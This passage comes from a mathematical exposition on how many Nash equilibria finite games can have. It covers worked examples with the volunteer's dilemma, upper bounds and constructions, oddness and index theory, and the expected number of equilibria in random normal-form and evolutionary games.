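which simplifies to (1 − p)⁴ = 1/16. The four fourth roots of 1/16 are 1/2, −1/2, i/2 and −i/2, so the solutions are

p = 1/2, p = 3/2, p = 1 − i/2 and p = 1 + i/2.

Only p = 1/2 is admissible. At p = 3/2, the probability that another player holds back would be −1/2. This value still satisfies the equation because only its fourth power appears there, and −1/2 and 1/2 have the same fourth power.

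We assumed that all players use the same p, and the equations imply this. Let Q be the product of all five players' probabilities of holding back. Each player's equation divides Q by that player's own probability of holding back and sets the result equal to 1/16. Each probability is therefore 16Q, so all five are equal. The game has four candidates in total, whereas a generic game with five players and two strategies each has 44.

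For n players, the equation is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = cost/benefit. If the cost is less than the benefit, its n − 1 solutions are evenly spaced on a circle in the complex plane, with centre 1 and radius less than 1. The circle crosses the real line between 0 and 1, at a point that is always a solution, and again above 1, at a point that is a solution only when n is odd. With 101 players there are 100 solutions, of which 98 are not real, one is greater than 1, and one is an equilibrium.

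### Three games with ten candidates each

The number of real candidates and the number of admissible ones can vary independently. Each of three games of format (3,3,3) has ten candidates:

| Game | Candidates | Real | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta's game with factored equations | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Abo and colleagues' example | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Portakal's example | 10 | 2 | 1 |

In the game of Abo and colleagues, six of the ten candidates form three complex conjugate pairs. The code published with their paper certifies that the other four are real. Approximate calculation puts all the probabilities in these four strictly between 0 and 1, which makes them totally mixed equilibria. In one of them, player 1 uses their first strategy with a probability of only about 0.01. Datta's game has more than twice as many real candidates but half as many equilibria.

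Portakal prints both real solutions of her example. In the admissible one, the three players mix in the proportions (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), (3/8, 3/8, 1/4) and (5/9, 1/9, 1/3). The other is roughly

(0.50, 0.20, 0.30), (24.11, −24.96, 1.85) and (−0.49, −0.01, 1.49).

Only the first player's numbers are valid probabilities. The first player's "expected payoff" in this solution is about 2,686, even though the largest payoff in that player's table is 200. An average of the payoffs cannot exceed 200, but a sum with weights such as 24.11 and −24.96 can.

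Some methods of solving the equations find each player's coordinates only up to a common factor, for instance (−2, −4, −8) instead of (1/7, 2/7, 4/7). As Vidunas notes, such a solution gives a totally mixed equilibrium if it is real and each player's numbers are either all positive or all negative. Dividing each player's numbers by their sum then gives that player's probabilities.

### When an unused strategy would earn more

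For smaller supports, an admissible solution must still satisfy the best-reply inequalities. Suppose player 1 in the running example always uses the first strategy, so p = 1. Player 2's equation then gives r = 1/3, and player 3's becomes 18q − 6 = 0, so q = 1/3. All the coordinates are valid probabilities, and players 2 and 3 are indifferent between their strategies.

Player 1's first strategy earns

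9 · (1/3)(1/3) + 3 · (2/3)(2/3) = 7/3,

but the second would earn

9 · (2/3)(1/3) + 3 · (1/3)(2/3) = 8/3.

Player 1 would therefore switch to the second strategy. The candidate (1, 1/3, 1/3) is an equilibrium of the smaller game in which player 1 has only the first strategy, but not of the full game, in which player 1 can also choose the second.

The running example has 16 candidates across all its supports: 8 pure profiles, 6 profiles in which exactly two players mix, and 2 in which all three mix. All of them are admissible, so only the best-reply inequalities can rule any out. The table gives the change in payoff for each player who switches alone to an unused strategy. A candidate is not an equilibrium if any of its entries is positive.

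| Candidate (p, q, r) | Change in payoff from switching | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | −9, −8, −12 | Yes |
| (1, 0, 0) | −3, −4, −6 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | −3, −4, −6 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | −9, −8, −2 | Yes |
| (1, 1, 0) | 3, 4, 12 | No |
| (1, 0, 1) | 9, 8, 6 | No |
| (0, 1, 1) | 9, 8, 6 | No |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3, 4, 2 | No |
| (0, 1/4, 1/3) | player 1: −1/2 | Yes |
| (1/3, 1, 1/4) | player 2: −1/3 | Yes |
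| (1/2, 1/2, 1) | player 3: −1/2 | Yes |
| (1, 1/3, 1/3) | player 1: 1/3 | No |
| (1/4, 0, 1/4) | player 2: 1/2 | No |
| (1/2, 1/2, 0) | player 3: 1/2 | No |
| (2/5, 1/2, 1/3) | no unused strategies | Yes |
| (1/2, 2/5, 1/4) | no unused strategies | Yes |

The game has nine equilibria, consisting of four pure profiles, three partly mixed ones and both totally mixed ones. Two of the programs that Turocy ran on this game found seven each, and together they found all nine.

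Two pure profiles that differ in only one player's choice cannot both be equilibria of a generic game, because that player would have to earn strictly more from each of the two strategies than from the other. So at most four of the cube's eight corners can be equilibria.

The candidates (1/2, 1/2, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 0) differ only in player 3's strategy. When players 1 and 2 both mix evenly, each makes the other indifferent whichever strategy player 3 uses, so both profiles solve the equations for their supports. But player 3 earns 3.5 from the first strategy and 3 from the second, so only (1/2, 1/2, 1) is an equilibrium.

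In Datta's single system for all supports, the last two tests both rule out negative values, one for the probabilities x and the other for the shortfalls v. For the running example, the system's solutions are the same 16 candidates. None has a negative x, but seven have a negative v.

Best-reply inequalities can also rule out many supports together, without solving for the candidates. In Orzech and Rinard's three-player game, suppose player 2 never uses the first strategy, so x₂ = 0. Player 1's payoff difference is then −1, so player 1 must use only the second strategy. With x₁ = 0, player 3's difference is also −1, so x₃ = 0. But player 2's difference is then 1, so player 2 must use the first strategy. This contradicts x₂ = 0, so no equilibrium has x₂ = 0. Orzech and Rinard rule out the other five ways of fixing one player's choice with similar arguments, so the totally mixed equilibrium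 is the only one.

In the volunteer's dilemma, the inequalities exclude far fewer of the partly mixed profiles. Suppose that k of the five players mix, where k is 2, 3 or 4, and the rest never volunteer. If each mixing player does not volunteer with probability s, then sᵏ⁻¹ = 1/16. The only solution between 0 and 1 is 1/16 for two mixing players, 1/4 for three and about 0.40 for four. If one of the remaining players volunteered, they would pay 1 for certain and gain 16 only if no mixing player volunteered, which has probability sᵏ. Their expected gain would be 16sᵏ = s, which is less than 1, so they prefer not to volunteer.

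Each choice of two, three or four mixing players therefore gives exactly one equilibrium, for a total of 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. There are also five pure equilibria, each with exactly one volunteer, and the totally mixed equilibrium with p = 1/2. No other equilibria exist, because if one player is certain to volunteer, nobody else will. The game therefore has 31 equilibria, one for each non-empty group of players who might volunteer.

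## The most and the fewest equilibria a game can have

All generic games of a given format have the same number of candidates, c(d), but the number that are equilibria varies. In the games that McKelvey and McLennan constructed to reach the maximum, every candidate is a totally mixed equilibrium.

### Games in which every candidate is an equilibrium

Their construction makes each equation a product of linear factors, chosen so that every solution consists of positive probabilities. For three players with two strategies each, the equations could be

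(q − 1/3)(r − 1/3) = 0

(p − 1/3)(r − 2/3) = 0

(p − 2/3)(q − 2/3) = 0.

Every coordinate of a solution is one of the constants in the factors, which all lie between 0 and 1, so both solutions, (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 1/3), are equilibria. With n such players, each probability appears in n − 1 equations. If it has a different constant between 0 and 1 in each of them, each of the !n derangements gives a different totally mixed equilibrium. For four players, the constants 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 are enough to give nine equilibria.

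With more strategies, each factor is a linear equation in one player's free probabilities. In format (3,3,3), each player has two free probabilities, so a mixed strategy is a point in a triangle and a factor is a line. The two opponents' four equations give four lines in that triangle. In a solution, each player's probabilities are the point where two of that player's four lines cross.

In Datta's game with factored equations, some crossing points lie outside the triangle, so eight of its ten solutions include negative numbers. To avoid this, we can draw four lines through the centre of the triangle in different directions and then shift each slightly so that no three meet at one point. All six crossing points are then close to the centre, and all ten solutions are equilibria.

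Datta showed in *Universality Of Nash Equilibria* (2003) that for any choice of lines, some game has these equations. Such a game has special payoffs, but each solution has multiplicity 1, so a small change in the payoffs moves the solution only slightly. Generic games nearby therefore have just as many totally mixed equilibria.

### Equilibria with any support

An equilibrium that leaves some strategies unused is a totally mixed equilibrium of a smaller game. Adding up the counts for all combinations of supports therefore gives an upper bound on the number of equilibria of every kind. Vidunas simplifies this to the sum of

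(k₁ + ... + kₙ)! / (k₁! ··· kₙ!)

over all whole numbers kᵢ from 0 to dᵢ − 1. For format (3,3,3) the bound is 271. For n players with two strategies each, it equals

n!(1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + ... + 1/n!),

which is the formula for !n with every minus sign changed to a plus. This is the integer part of e · n!, so the bound is 16 for three players, 65 for four and 326 for five.

The bound is too high because it ignores the best-reply inequalities. The running example has 16 candidates across all its supports but only nine equilibria, and nine is the most that any generic game of its format can have. Vidunas splits the nine into four pure equilibria, three in which two players mix, and two totally mixed ones. There can be at most four pure equilibria because neighbouring corners of the cube cannot both be equilibria. Vidunas applies the same reasoning to the profiles in which two players mix, but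 the argument is incomplete there because those two may mix differently when the third player switches. The signs introduced below complete it.

*The Maximal Generic Number of Pure Nash Equilibria* (McLennan, 1997) shows that the maximum number of pure equilibria in any format is the product of the players' numbers of strategies, divided by the largest of these numbers. There cannot be more, because the player with the most strategies has only one best reply to each combination of the others' pure strategies.

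A game reaches the maximum if every player gets 1 when the sum of the chosen strategies' numbers is divisible by m, and 0 otherwise. Here each player's strategies are numbered from 0, and m is the largest number of strategies any player has. When the sum is divisible by m, a player who deviates alone changes it by less than m, so it is no longer divisible and the payoff drops to 0. The maximum is 4 for format (2,2,2), 9 for (3,3,3) and 6 for (2,3,4).

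In *Geometry of the sets of Nash equilibria in mixed extensions*, Vujić (2022) constructs games for n players with two strategies each in which the number of equilibria is more than half of Vidunas's bound. These games are special cases of McKelvey and McLennan's factored games.

Suppose that some players in a factored game mix and the rest use pure strategies. A pure player has sign +1 when using the first strategy and −1 when using the second. A factor such as r − 1/3 is positive if player 3 uses the first strategy and negative if player 3 uses the second, so the sign of a pure player's payoff difference is the product of the other pure players' signs and a constant. The player's strategy is therefore a best reply when the product of all the pure players' signs equals a value, +1 or −1, that depends on the player. If this value is the same for all the pure players, exactly half of their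 strategy combinations are equilibria, and otherwise none are.

Vujić shows that suitable factors make the requirements agree in every case. The game then has all !n totally mixed equilibria and half of the other candidates.

| Players | Most pure equilibria | Most totally mixed equilibria | Equilibria of all kinds in Vujić's games | Vidunas's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 37 | 65 |
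| 5 | 16 | 44 | 185 | 326 |
| 6 | 32 | 265 | 1,111 | 1,957 |

Whether a game with four or more players can have more equilibria than Vujić's is an open question.

### Two players

In a generic two-player game, each pair of supports gives at most one equilibrium, and none unless the supports have the same size. If both players have d strategies, C(2d, d) − 1 pairs of supports can therefore give an equilibrium.

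The number of equilibria can still grow exponentially with d. In the simplest coordination game, two players each pick a number from 1 to d, and both earn 1 if the numbers match and 0 if they differ. If both players mix evenly among the same k numbers, picking any of those numbers earns 1/k on average and picking any other earns 0, so this is an equilibrium. The game has one such equilibrium for each non-empty set of numbers, or 2ᵈ − 1 in total.

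Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured in 1997 that no generic two-player game with d strategies for each player has more than 2^d − 1 equilibria. Hans Keiding proved the conjecture for four strategies in the same year, and Andrew McLennan and In-Uck Park gave another proof in 1999. Bernhard von Stengel refuted it for six strategies, also in 1999, with a game that has 75 equilibria, more than the conjectured maximum of 63.

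This example leads to a counterexample for every larger d. If a game has positive payoffs and E equilibria, we can give each player one extra strategy, where both players earn 1 if both use it and 0 if only one does. The E old equilibria remain, both players using the extra strategy is a new one, and each old equilibrium can be mixed with the new one in exactly one way to form another equilibrium. The larger game therefore has 2E + 1 equilibria. Starting from 75, this gives 151 for seven strategies, more than the conjectured maximum of 127.

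The case of five strategies stayed open until 2024, when Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* that the maximum is 31, as Quint and Shubik had predicted.

The best general upper bound, due to Keiding, comes from geometry. Suppose all payoffs are positive, and give each of player 1's d strategies a non-negative weight so that none of player 2's strategies earns more than 1. The possible lists of weights form a d-dimensional polytope defined by 2d inequalities. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. At an equilibrium of a generic game, exactly d of the inequalities hold with equality, one for each strategy that player 1 leaves unused and one for each best reply of player 2. Player 1's strategy at each equilibrium therefore corresponds to a different corner of the polytope.

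Peter McMullen proved in 1970 the maximum number of corners such a polytope can have. For d = 6 the maximum is 112. One of these corners is the origin, which is not a strategy, so there are at most 111 equilibria. In von Stengel's games, both players' polytopes have the maximum number of corners.

| Strategies each | Coordination game | Most equilibria in these constructions | Best upper bound | Pairs of supports of equal size |
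|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 69 |
| 5 | 31 | 31 | 31 | 251 |
| 6 | 63 | 75 | 111 | 923 |
| 8 | 255 | 383 | 659 | 12,869 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2,003 | 4,003 | 184,755 |

For large d, von Stengel's number grows roughly like 2.414ᵈ/√d and the upper bound like 2.6ᵈ/√d. Both rates date from the 1990s, and nobody has narrowed the gap. In *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games*, Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel (2026) show that when each player has six strategies, no other way of matching von Stengel's two polytopes gives more than 75 equilibria, so a game with more would need polytopes of a different shape.

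The same paper nearly closes the gap for games in which one player has a fixed number of strategies and the other has a growing number, n. In these games, the number of equilibria can come within a fraction of order 1/n of the upper bound. If one player has three strategies, the maximum is 2n + 1 for n = 3 and every n ≥ 5, but only 7 for n = 4. When one player has four strategies and the other has five, an exhaustive computer search found a maximum of 17, well below the upper bound of 26 obtained by counting corners.

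In one of the paper's examples, player 1 has three strategies and player 2 has six. Player 1 picks a number from 1 to 3. Player 2 picks a number from 1 to 3 and one of two modes. Player 1 earns 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise. In the first mode, player 2 earns 9 for a match and 0 otherwise. In the second, player 2 earns 2 for a match and 4 otherwise. The game has 13 equilibria. Player 1 uses a single number in three of them, two numbers in another three, and all three numbers in the other seven.

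A generic zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, but slightly more general games can have exponentially many. In a rank-1 game, the sum of the two players' payoffs is the product of a number that depends only on player 1's choice and a number that depends only on player 2's. Von Stengel (2012), in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria*, constructs such games with 2ᵈ − 1 equilibria. He leaves open whether a generic rank-1 game can have more than 2ᵈ.

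### Why there is at least one equilibrium

Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in every finite game. In his 1951 proof, Nash takes an arbitrary profile and calculates a gain for each pure strategy. The gain is how much more the strategy would earn than the player's current average, or 0 if it would not earn more. Adding each gain to the strategy's probability and dividing by the player's new total gives a new profile that depends continuously on the old one.

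By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a cube, or any similar shape without holes, to itself leaves at least one point fixed. Suppose Nash's map leaves a profile unchanged. Each player uses at least one strategy that earns no more than the player's average payoff, so its gain is 0. If any of the player's other strategies had a positive gain, dividing by the new total would lower this strategy's probability. All gains must therefore be 0, so the profile is an equilibrium.

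Nash's argument covers all supports and inequalities together. It proves that at least one combination of supports gives an equilibrium, but it doesn't identify which one. Bézout's theorem cannot replace it, because the theorem applies to the equations for one combination of supports at a time, and for any given combination all the solutions may be complex or out of range.

A game may also have only one equilibrium, however many candidates it has. Orzech and Rinard's games have !n totally mixed candidates but only one equilibrium. Vujić cites a more general result by David Kreps from 1981, that a totally mixed profile is the only equilibrium of some game in a given format if and only if that format is balanced.

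### Why the number is odd

Wilson proved in 1971 that a generic game has an odd number of equilibria, and Harsanyi gave another proof in 1973. Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson had proved the two-player case in 1964.

Wilson compares the game with a smaller one in which one player must use a particular strategy. In a game of format (2,2,2), for example, player 1 might have to use the first strategy. Consider the profiles in which players 2 and 3 both play best replies and player 1's second strategy earns at least as much as the first, whatever the value of p. In a generic game, these profiles form separate curves, and every curve that is not a closed loop has two endpoints. At an endpoint, one of three things happens:

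- p reaches 0, and the profile is an equilibrium of the full game.
- Player 1's two strategies become equally good, and the profile is again an equilibrium of the full game.
- p reaches 1 while the second strategy is still better, and the profile is an equilibrium of the smaller game only.

In the running example, seven equilibria of the full game and one of the smaller game are endpoints. The profiles (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) are equilibria of both games and are not endpoints, so the full game has nine equilibria and the smaller game has three. Since endpoints come in pairs, the numbers of equilibria in the two games are always both odd or both even. Repeating the step eventually leaves a game with only one profile and therefore one equilibrium, so every generic game has an odd number of equilibria.

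A generic (2,2,2) game can have at most two totally mixed equilibria, so by the same theorem, if all its equilibria are totally mixed, it has exactly one. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) quotes Quint and Shubik's proof that for each odd number from 1 to 2ᵈ − 1, the coordination game's total, some two-player game with d strategies for each player has exactly that many equilibria.

Bich and Fixary (2024), in *Oddness of the number of Nash equilibria*, extend the theorem to large classes of games with polynomial payoffs. Players need not choose from a finite list, but polynomial equations and inequalities must define the sets they choose from. The applications include network models of juvenile delinquency, education, and research and development. The number of equilibria is not always odd when choices are continuous. The price-setting game of Judd and colleagues has two equilibria with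 definite prices at some market sizes and none at others.

### The index

A second proof of oddness gives each equilibrium a sign, called its index. The idea is easiest to see for a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, whose fixed points are where its graph meets the diagonal y = x. The graph starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Suppose it meets the diagonal only by crossing it. If we count +1 for each downward crossing and −1 for each upward one, the signs alternate, beginning and ending with +1, so they add up to +1 and the number of fixed points is odd.

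The same holds for the equilibria of a generic game. To find the index of an equilibrium, we keep only the strategies in use and take the payoff differences that the indifference equations set to zero. Their derivatives with respect to the free probabilities form a square matrix, the Jacobian. The index is the sign of its determinant, reversed if the number of free probabilities is odd. A pure equilibrium has no free probabilities, and its index is +1.

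| Equilibria of the running example | Determinant | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Four pure equilibria | none | +1 each |
| (0, 1/4, 1/3) | −96 | −1 |
| (1/3, 1, 1/4) | −216 | −1 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1) | −288 | −1 |
| (2/5, 1/2, 1/3) | −24 | +1 |
| (1/2, 2/5, 1/4) | 24 | −1 |

Five equilibria have index +1 and four have index −1, so the sum is +1.

Every pure equilibrium has index +1, and the indices of all the equilibria sum to +1, so a game with k pure equilibria must also have at least k − 1 mixed equilibria with index −1. Faruk Gül, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti reached this conclusion in 1993. The running example has four pure equilibria, so it must have at least three mixed ones.

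The index also shows why a generic (2,2,2) game has at most nine equilibria. If four are pure, they occupy alternate corners of the cube, so each of the six faces contains two. Each face is a two-player game whose equilibria also have indices that add up to +1, so the mixed equilibrium on each face has index −1. Some of these six are not equilibria of the full game, because the third player's strategy is not a best reply.

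Two totally mixed equilibria always have opposite indices, because eliminating two of the unknowns leaves a quadratic, and the index depends on whether the quadratic is rising or falling at the root. Suppose the game has four pure equilibria. If it also has two totally mixed equilibria, their indices cancel, so exactly three faces must contribute an equilibrium, for a total of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. If it has one totally mixed equilibrium, at most four faces contribute, and the total is at most nine. If it has none, the total is seven. With three pure equilibria, the same reasoning gives a total of at most seven. With two or fewer pure equilibria, the total is at most 2 + 6 + 2 = 10, and since it must be odd, at most nine.

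Ickstadt and colleagues used the index in a similar way for two players with five strategies each. If an edge of the polytope joins two corners that correspond to equilibria, those equilibria have opposite indices. The three corners of a triangular face are all joined to each other, so at least one does not correspond to an equilibrium. Keiding had used such triangles to lower the upper bound from 19 to 15 for games with four strategies each.

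More generally, no edge can join two corners with index +1 or two corners with index −1. If we count the origin as an equilibrium with index −1, the two groups have the same size. These two facts limit how many corners can correspond to equilibria. Ickstadt and colleagues checked the limit by computer for all 159,375 types of polytope with the largest possible number of corners, and used further arguments for the other types.

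### Equilibria with other indices

Some games have an even number of equilibria, and some equilibria have an index other than +1 or −1. Suppose two players have two strategies each, and both earn 1 if they both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise. This game has exactly two equilibria, one in which both use their first strategy and one in which both use their second. The first equilibrium has index +1 and the second has index 0. The second disappears if a player's payoff for choosing the first strategy while the other chooses the second rises slightly above 0.

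Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, discusses a three-player example by E. Solan and O. N. Solan in which everyone mixes evenly between two strategies. Let z, x and y be the amounts by which the first-strategy probabilities of players 1, 2 and 3 exceed 1/2. The indifference equations are

x − y + xy = 0

y − z + yz = 0

z − x + zx = 0.

The first equation gives y = x/(1 − x), the second then gives z = x/(1 − 2x), and the third gives x = x/(1 − 3x), or 3x² = 0. The solution x = y = z = 0 has multiplicity 2, and its Jacobian matrix has determinant 0. A small change in the payoffs either splits the equilibrium into two with opposite indices or removes it, so the equilibrium has index 0.

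This approach is often hard to use, because it is unclear how small the payoff changes must be or how many equilibria they will produce. Pahl's method instead calculates the index directly from the polynomials. He uses it to prove that every integer is the index of an isolated totally mixed equilibrium in some three-player game. With two players, such an equilibrium can only have index +1 or −1. If an equilibrium has index 5, any small change that makes the game generic splits it into at least five, since each new equilibrium contributes only +1 or −1 to the total.

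An equilibrium with a nonzero index cannot disappear when the payoffs change slightly. An equilibrium with index 0 may also survive all slight changes, but Pahl proves that this cannot happen if the equilibrium is isolated and totally mixed and its Jacobian matrix has rank one below the maximum. The even mixture in the Solans' example meets these conditions and has index 0, so some arbitrarily small changes in the payoffs leave no equilibrium near it.

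## How many equilibria a random game has

On average, a random game has far fewer equilibria than the maximum for its format. This average depends on how we draw the payoffs, just as the average number of real roots of a single random polynomial depends on how we draw its coefficients.

### One random polynomial

Mark Kac studied random polynomials in 1943. In the simplest model, every coefficient is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, a bell curve centred on 0. According to *How many zeros of a random sparse polynomial are real?* (2019), a polynomial of degree m then has about

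(2/π) ln m + 0.63

real roots on average. That is 3.6 roots for degree 100 and 6.5 for degree 10,000.

In 1993 Eric Kostlan examined random polynomials of degree m in which the coefficient of xᵏ has variance C(m, k), so the middle coefficients vary more than the outer ones. The average number of real roots is exactly √m, which is 10 for degree 100 and 100 for degree 10,000.

For a quadratic ax² + bx + c, Kostlan's model gives a and c variance 1 and b variance 2. Let b = √2·z, a + c = √2·u and a − c = √2·v. Then u, v and z are independent normal draws with variance 1, and

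b² − 4ac = 2(z² + v² − u²).

The roots are real when u² is less than z² + v². The point (u, v, z) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and a fraction 1/√2 of directions, about 71%, satisfy this condition. The average number of real roots is therefore 2/√2 = √2. In Kac's model, b has variance 1, and about 65% of quadratics have real roots.

The difference grows with the degree because the two models differ in which terms are largest at each x. In Kac's model, the first few terms outweigh the rest at x = 1/2 and the last few do at x = 2, so the polynomial rarely changes sign except near 1 and −1. In Kostlan's model, the largest terms at x are those with k near mx²/(1 + x²). As x grows, terms with new random coefficients keep becoming the largest, and the polynomial can change sign each time.

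McLennan (2005), in *Supplement to "The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game"*, explains why Kostlan's model is a natural choice. If we write the quadratic as ax² + bxy + cy², a root is a direction in the plane. In Kostlan's model, rotating the plane changes the coefficients but not their distribution. Every direction is therefore equally likely to be a root, so on average half of the real roots are positive. Apart from changes of scale, no other model with independent normal coefficients centred on 0 keeps the same distribution under rotation.

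### The square-root law

Kostlan also considered N equations of degree m in N unknowns and found an average of √(mᴺ) real solutions. Michael Shub and Stephen Smale extended this in 1993 to equations of any degrees, showing that under the rotation-invariant distribution, the average number of real solutions is the square root of the Bézout number. For example, two random quadratics in two unknowns have four complex solutions, and on average two of them are real.

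This law assumes complete equations, so it does not apply directly to games. For three complete quadratics in three unknowns the average is √8, or about 2.83, but a generic game of format (2,2,2) has only two candidates.

*The Expected Number of Real Roots of a Multihomogeneous System* (McLennan, 1999) extended the theory to equations with separate blocks of unknowns. Its distribution of coefficients stays the same when we rotate any one block. In a game's indifference equations, no probability is raised to a power above one, so every coefficient has the same variance, and we can produce this distribution by drawing all the payoffs independently from one normal distribution. If a player has three or more strategies, that player's equations share some payoffs, but we can combine the equations into independent ones with the same solutions.

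In McLennan's formula, the average number of real solutions is a constant times the average absolute value of a random determinant. The matrix has a normal draw wherever an unknown appears in an equation and a 0 elsewhere. For format (2,2,2), the average is

(π/2)^(3/2) × the average of |z₁z₂z₃ + z₄z₅z₆|,

where the z's are independent normal draws with variance 1. Each of the two products corresponds to a derangement. Averaging over z₃ and z₆ first reduces the expression to

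(π/2) × the average of √(X² + Y²), with X = z₁z₂ and Y = z₄z₅.

The square root is the diagonal of a rectangle with sides |X| and |Y|, which each average 2/π. The average diagonal is at least as long as the diagonal of a rectangle with average sides, so the average number of real solutions is at least (π/2) · √2 · (2/π) = √2. The actual average is about 1.67. Since a generic game of this format has either two real solutions or none, about 84% of random games have two.

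McLennan proves the same kind of bound for every system with blocks. In such a system, the average number of real solutions is at least the square root of the maximum count. For format (3,3,3), on average at least √10, or about 3.2, of the ten candidates are real.

For n players with two strategies each, the determinant also gives an upper bound. Its average absolute value is at most the square root of its average square. That average square is !n, because the products for different derangements are uncorrelated. The average number of real solutions therefore lies between √(!n) and (π/2)^(n/2) · √(!n). For ten players, the average is between about 1,160 and 11,050 of the 1,334,961 candidates.

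### From real solutions to equilibria

McLennan's *The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game* (2005) gives a formula for the average number of equilibria with any given supports. In his model, each player's list of payoffs is a random point on a sphere. This is equivalent to drawing the payoffs independently from a normal distribution, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number does not change the equilibria.

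The formula has two factors. The first is the average number of totally mixed equilibria in the smaller game that contains only the strategies in use. The second is the chance that no unused strategy would give its player a higher payoff.

The first factor is the average number of real solutions times the chance that all the probabilities in a solution are positive. If we again define a player's mixture of d strategies only up to a common factor, it is a list of d numbers that must all have the same sign. By rotation invariance, all 2ᵈ combinations of signs are equally likely, so the numbers all have the same sign with probability 2/2ᵈ = 1/2ᵈ⁻¹. Multiplying over the players gives 1/2ᴰ, where D is the number of indifference equations.

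For the second factor, consider a player who uses k of their d strategies. Against the other players' mixtures, the payoff of each strategy is a normal draw, scaled to have variance 1. The strategies in use all earn the same payoff, which has the distribution of an average of k such draws. The d − k unused strategies must all earn less. If k = 1, the chance of this is 1/d. If only one strategy is unused, the chance is 1/2 by symmetry. With two strategies in use and two unused, it is about 0.304. This is more than 1/4 because a high shared payoff makes both unused strategies likely to earn less.

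For format (2,2,2), the parts combine as follows.

| Players who mix | Combinations of supports | Average real solutions | Chance that probabilities are positive | Chance that unused strategies are no better | Average number of equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Two | 6 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 1.67 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.21 |

The total is about 1.96, compared with a maximum of nine. The next table gives the averages for other small formats. The ranges for four and five players come from the bounds on the number of real solutions.

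| Format | Average number of equilibria | Largest number known |
|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 1.25 | 3 |
| (3,3) | 1.63 | 7 |
| (4,4) | 2.10 | 15 |
| (5,5) | 2.69 | 31 |
| (2,2,2) | 1.96 | 9 |
| (2,2,2,2) | 3.5 to 3.8 | 37 |
| (2,2,2,2,2) | 6.7 to 8.6 | 185 |

Many small games have only one equilibrium. A generic game has an odd number of equilibria, so any generic game with more than one has at least three. The share of games with more than one is therefore at most half the amount by which the average number of equilibria exceeds 1. For format (2,2,2) this bound is 48%, so more than half of random games of that format have a single equilibrium. A generic (2,2) game has either one or three equilibria, so the bound is exact for that format, and exactly one game in eight has three.

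### How fast the average grows

For two players, supports of equal size give exactly one real solution, so the formula reduces to integrals of the normal distribution. McLennan and Berg (2005), in *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*, worked out how the average grows. Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, gives a sharper version of their result. If both players have d strategies and d is large, the average is about

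1.75 · 1.325ᵈ/√d.

When each player has 100 strategies, a random game has about 3 × 10¹¹ equilibria on average, far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) equilibria of a coordination game of the same size.

In most of these equilibria, each player uses about 32% of their strategies, but most large games also have equilibria in which each player uses only a few. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta prove in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* that, for any fixed k ≥ 2, the probability that a random game has an equilibrium in which each player uses at most k strategies tends to one as the game grows.

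Berg and Weigt had already used methods from the physics of disordered materials to estimate that the number of equilibria is exponentially large (*Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, 1999). Their estimate, like McLennan and Berg's result, is for the average number of equilibria, which a few games with very many equilibria can raise. At most 1% of games can have more than 100 times the average, but most may have far fewer equilibria than average.

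The average also grows when we add players. With n players and two strategies each, a real solution is a totally mixed equilibrium with probability 1/2ⁿ, so there are at least √(!n)/2ⁿ such equilibria on average. This bound is about 0.18 for three players, 1.1 for ten and 900 for twenty. Because !n grows faster than any exponential function of n, the bound does too.

### Evolutionary games

*On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game* (Duong and Han, 2014) calculates how many internal equilibria a random evolutionary game has on average.

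With two strategies, let y be the ratio of the first strategy's share of the population to the second's. For n players the equation is

β₀ + C(n−1, 1)β₁y + C(n−1, 2)β₂y² + ... + βₙ₋₁yⁿ⁻¹ = 0,

where βₖ is the payoff difference between the two strategies when k of the other players use the first. Only positive roots count. If the β's are independent normal draws with equal variance, the standard deviation of each coefficient is proportional to C(n−1, k). In Kostlan's model it would be proportional to the square root of that number, so the square-root law does not apply here.

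In 2012, Han, Arne Traulsen and Chaitanya Gokhale studied small games by solving the equations directly. With two strategies, this was possible only for games with up to five players. Duong and Han instead integrated a formula for the density of the roots. The table shows the average numbers of equilibria they found, with the maximum from Bézout's theorem in parentheses.

| Players | Two strategies | Three strategies | Four strategies |
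|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 (1) | 0.25 (1) | 0.125 (1) |
| 3 | 0.77 (2) | 0.57 (4) | 0.41 (8) |
| 5 | 1.16 (4) | 1.29 (16) | 1.39 (64) |
| 10 | 1.84 (9) | 3.27 (81) | 5.66 (729) |

With two players and m strategies, the average is exactly 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, so each extra strategy halves it. With five or more players, extra strategies raise the average instead.

For three or more strategies, Duong and Han assumed that the equations are independent, although the equations all share the payoffs of one strategy. They describe this assumption as restrictive, but it does not affect the averages if the payoffs are independent normal draws with equal variance. With three strategies, for instance, we can replace the two equations with their sum and their difference, which have the same solutions and independent coefficients.

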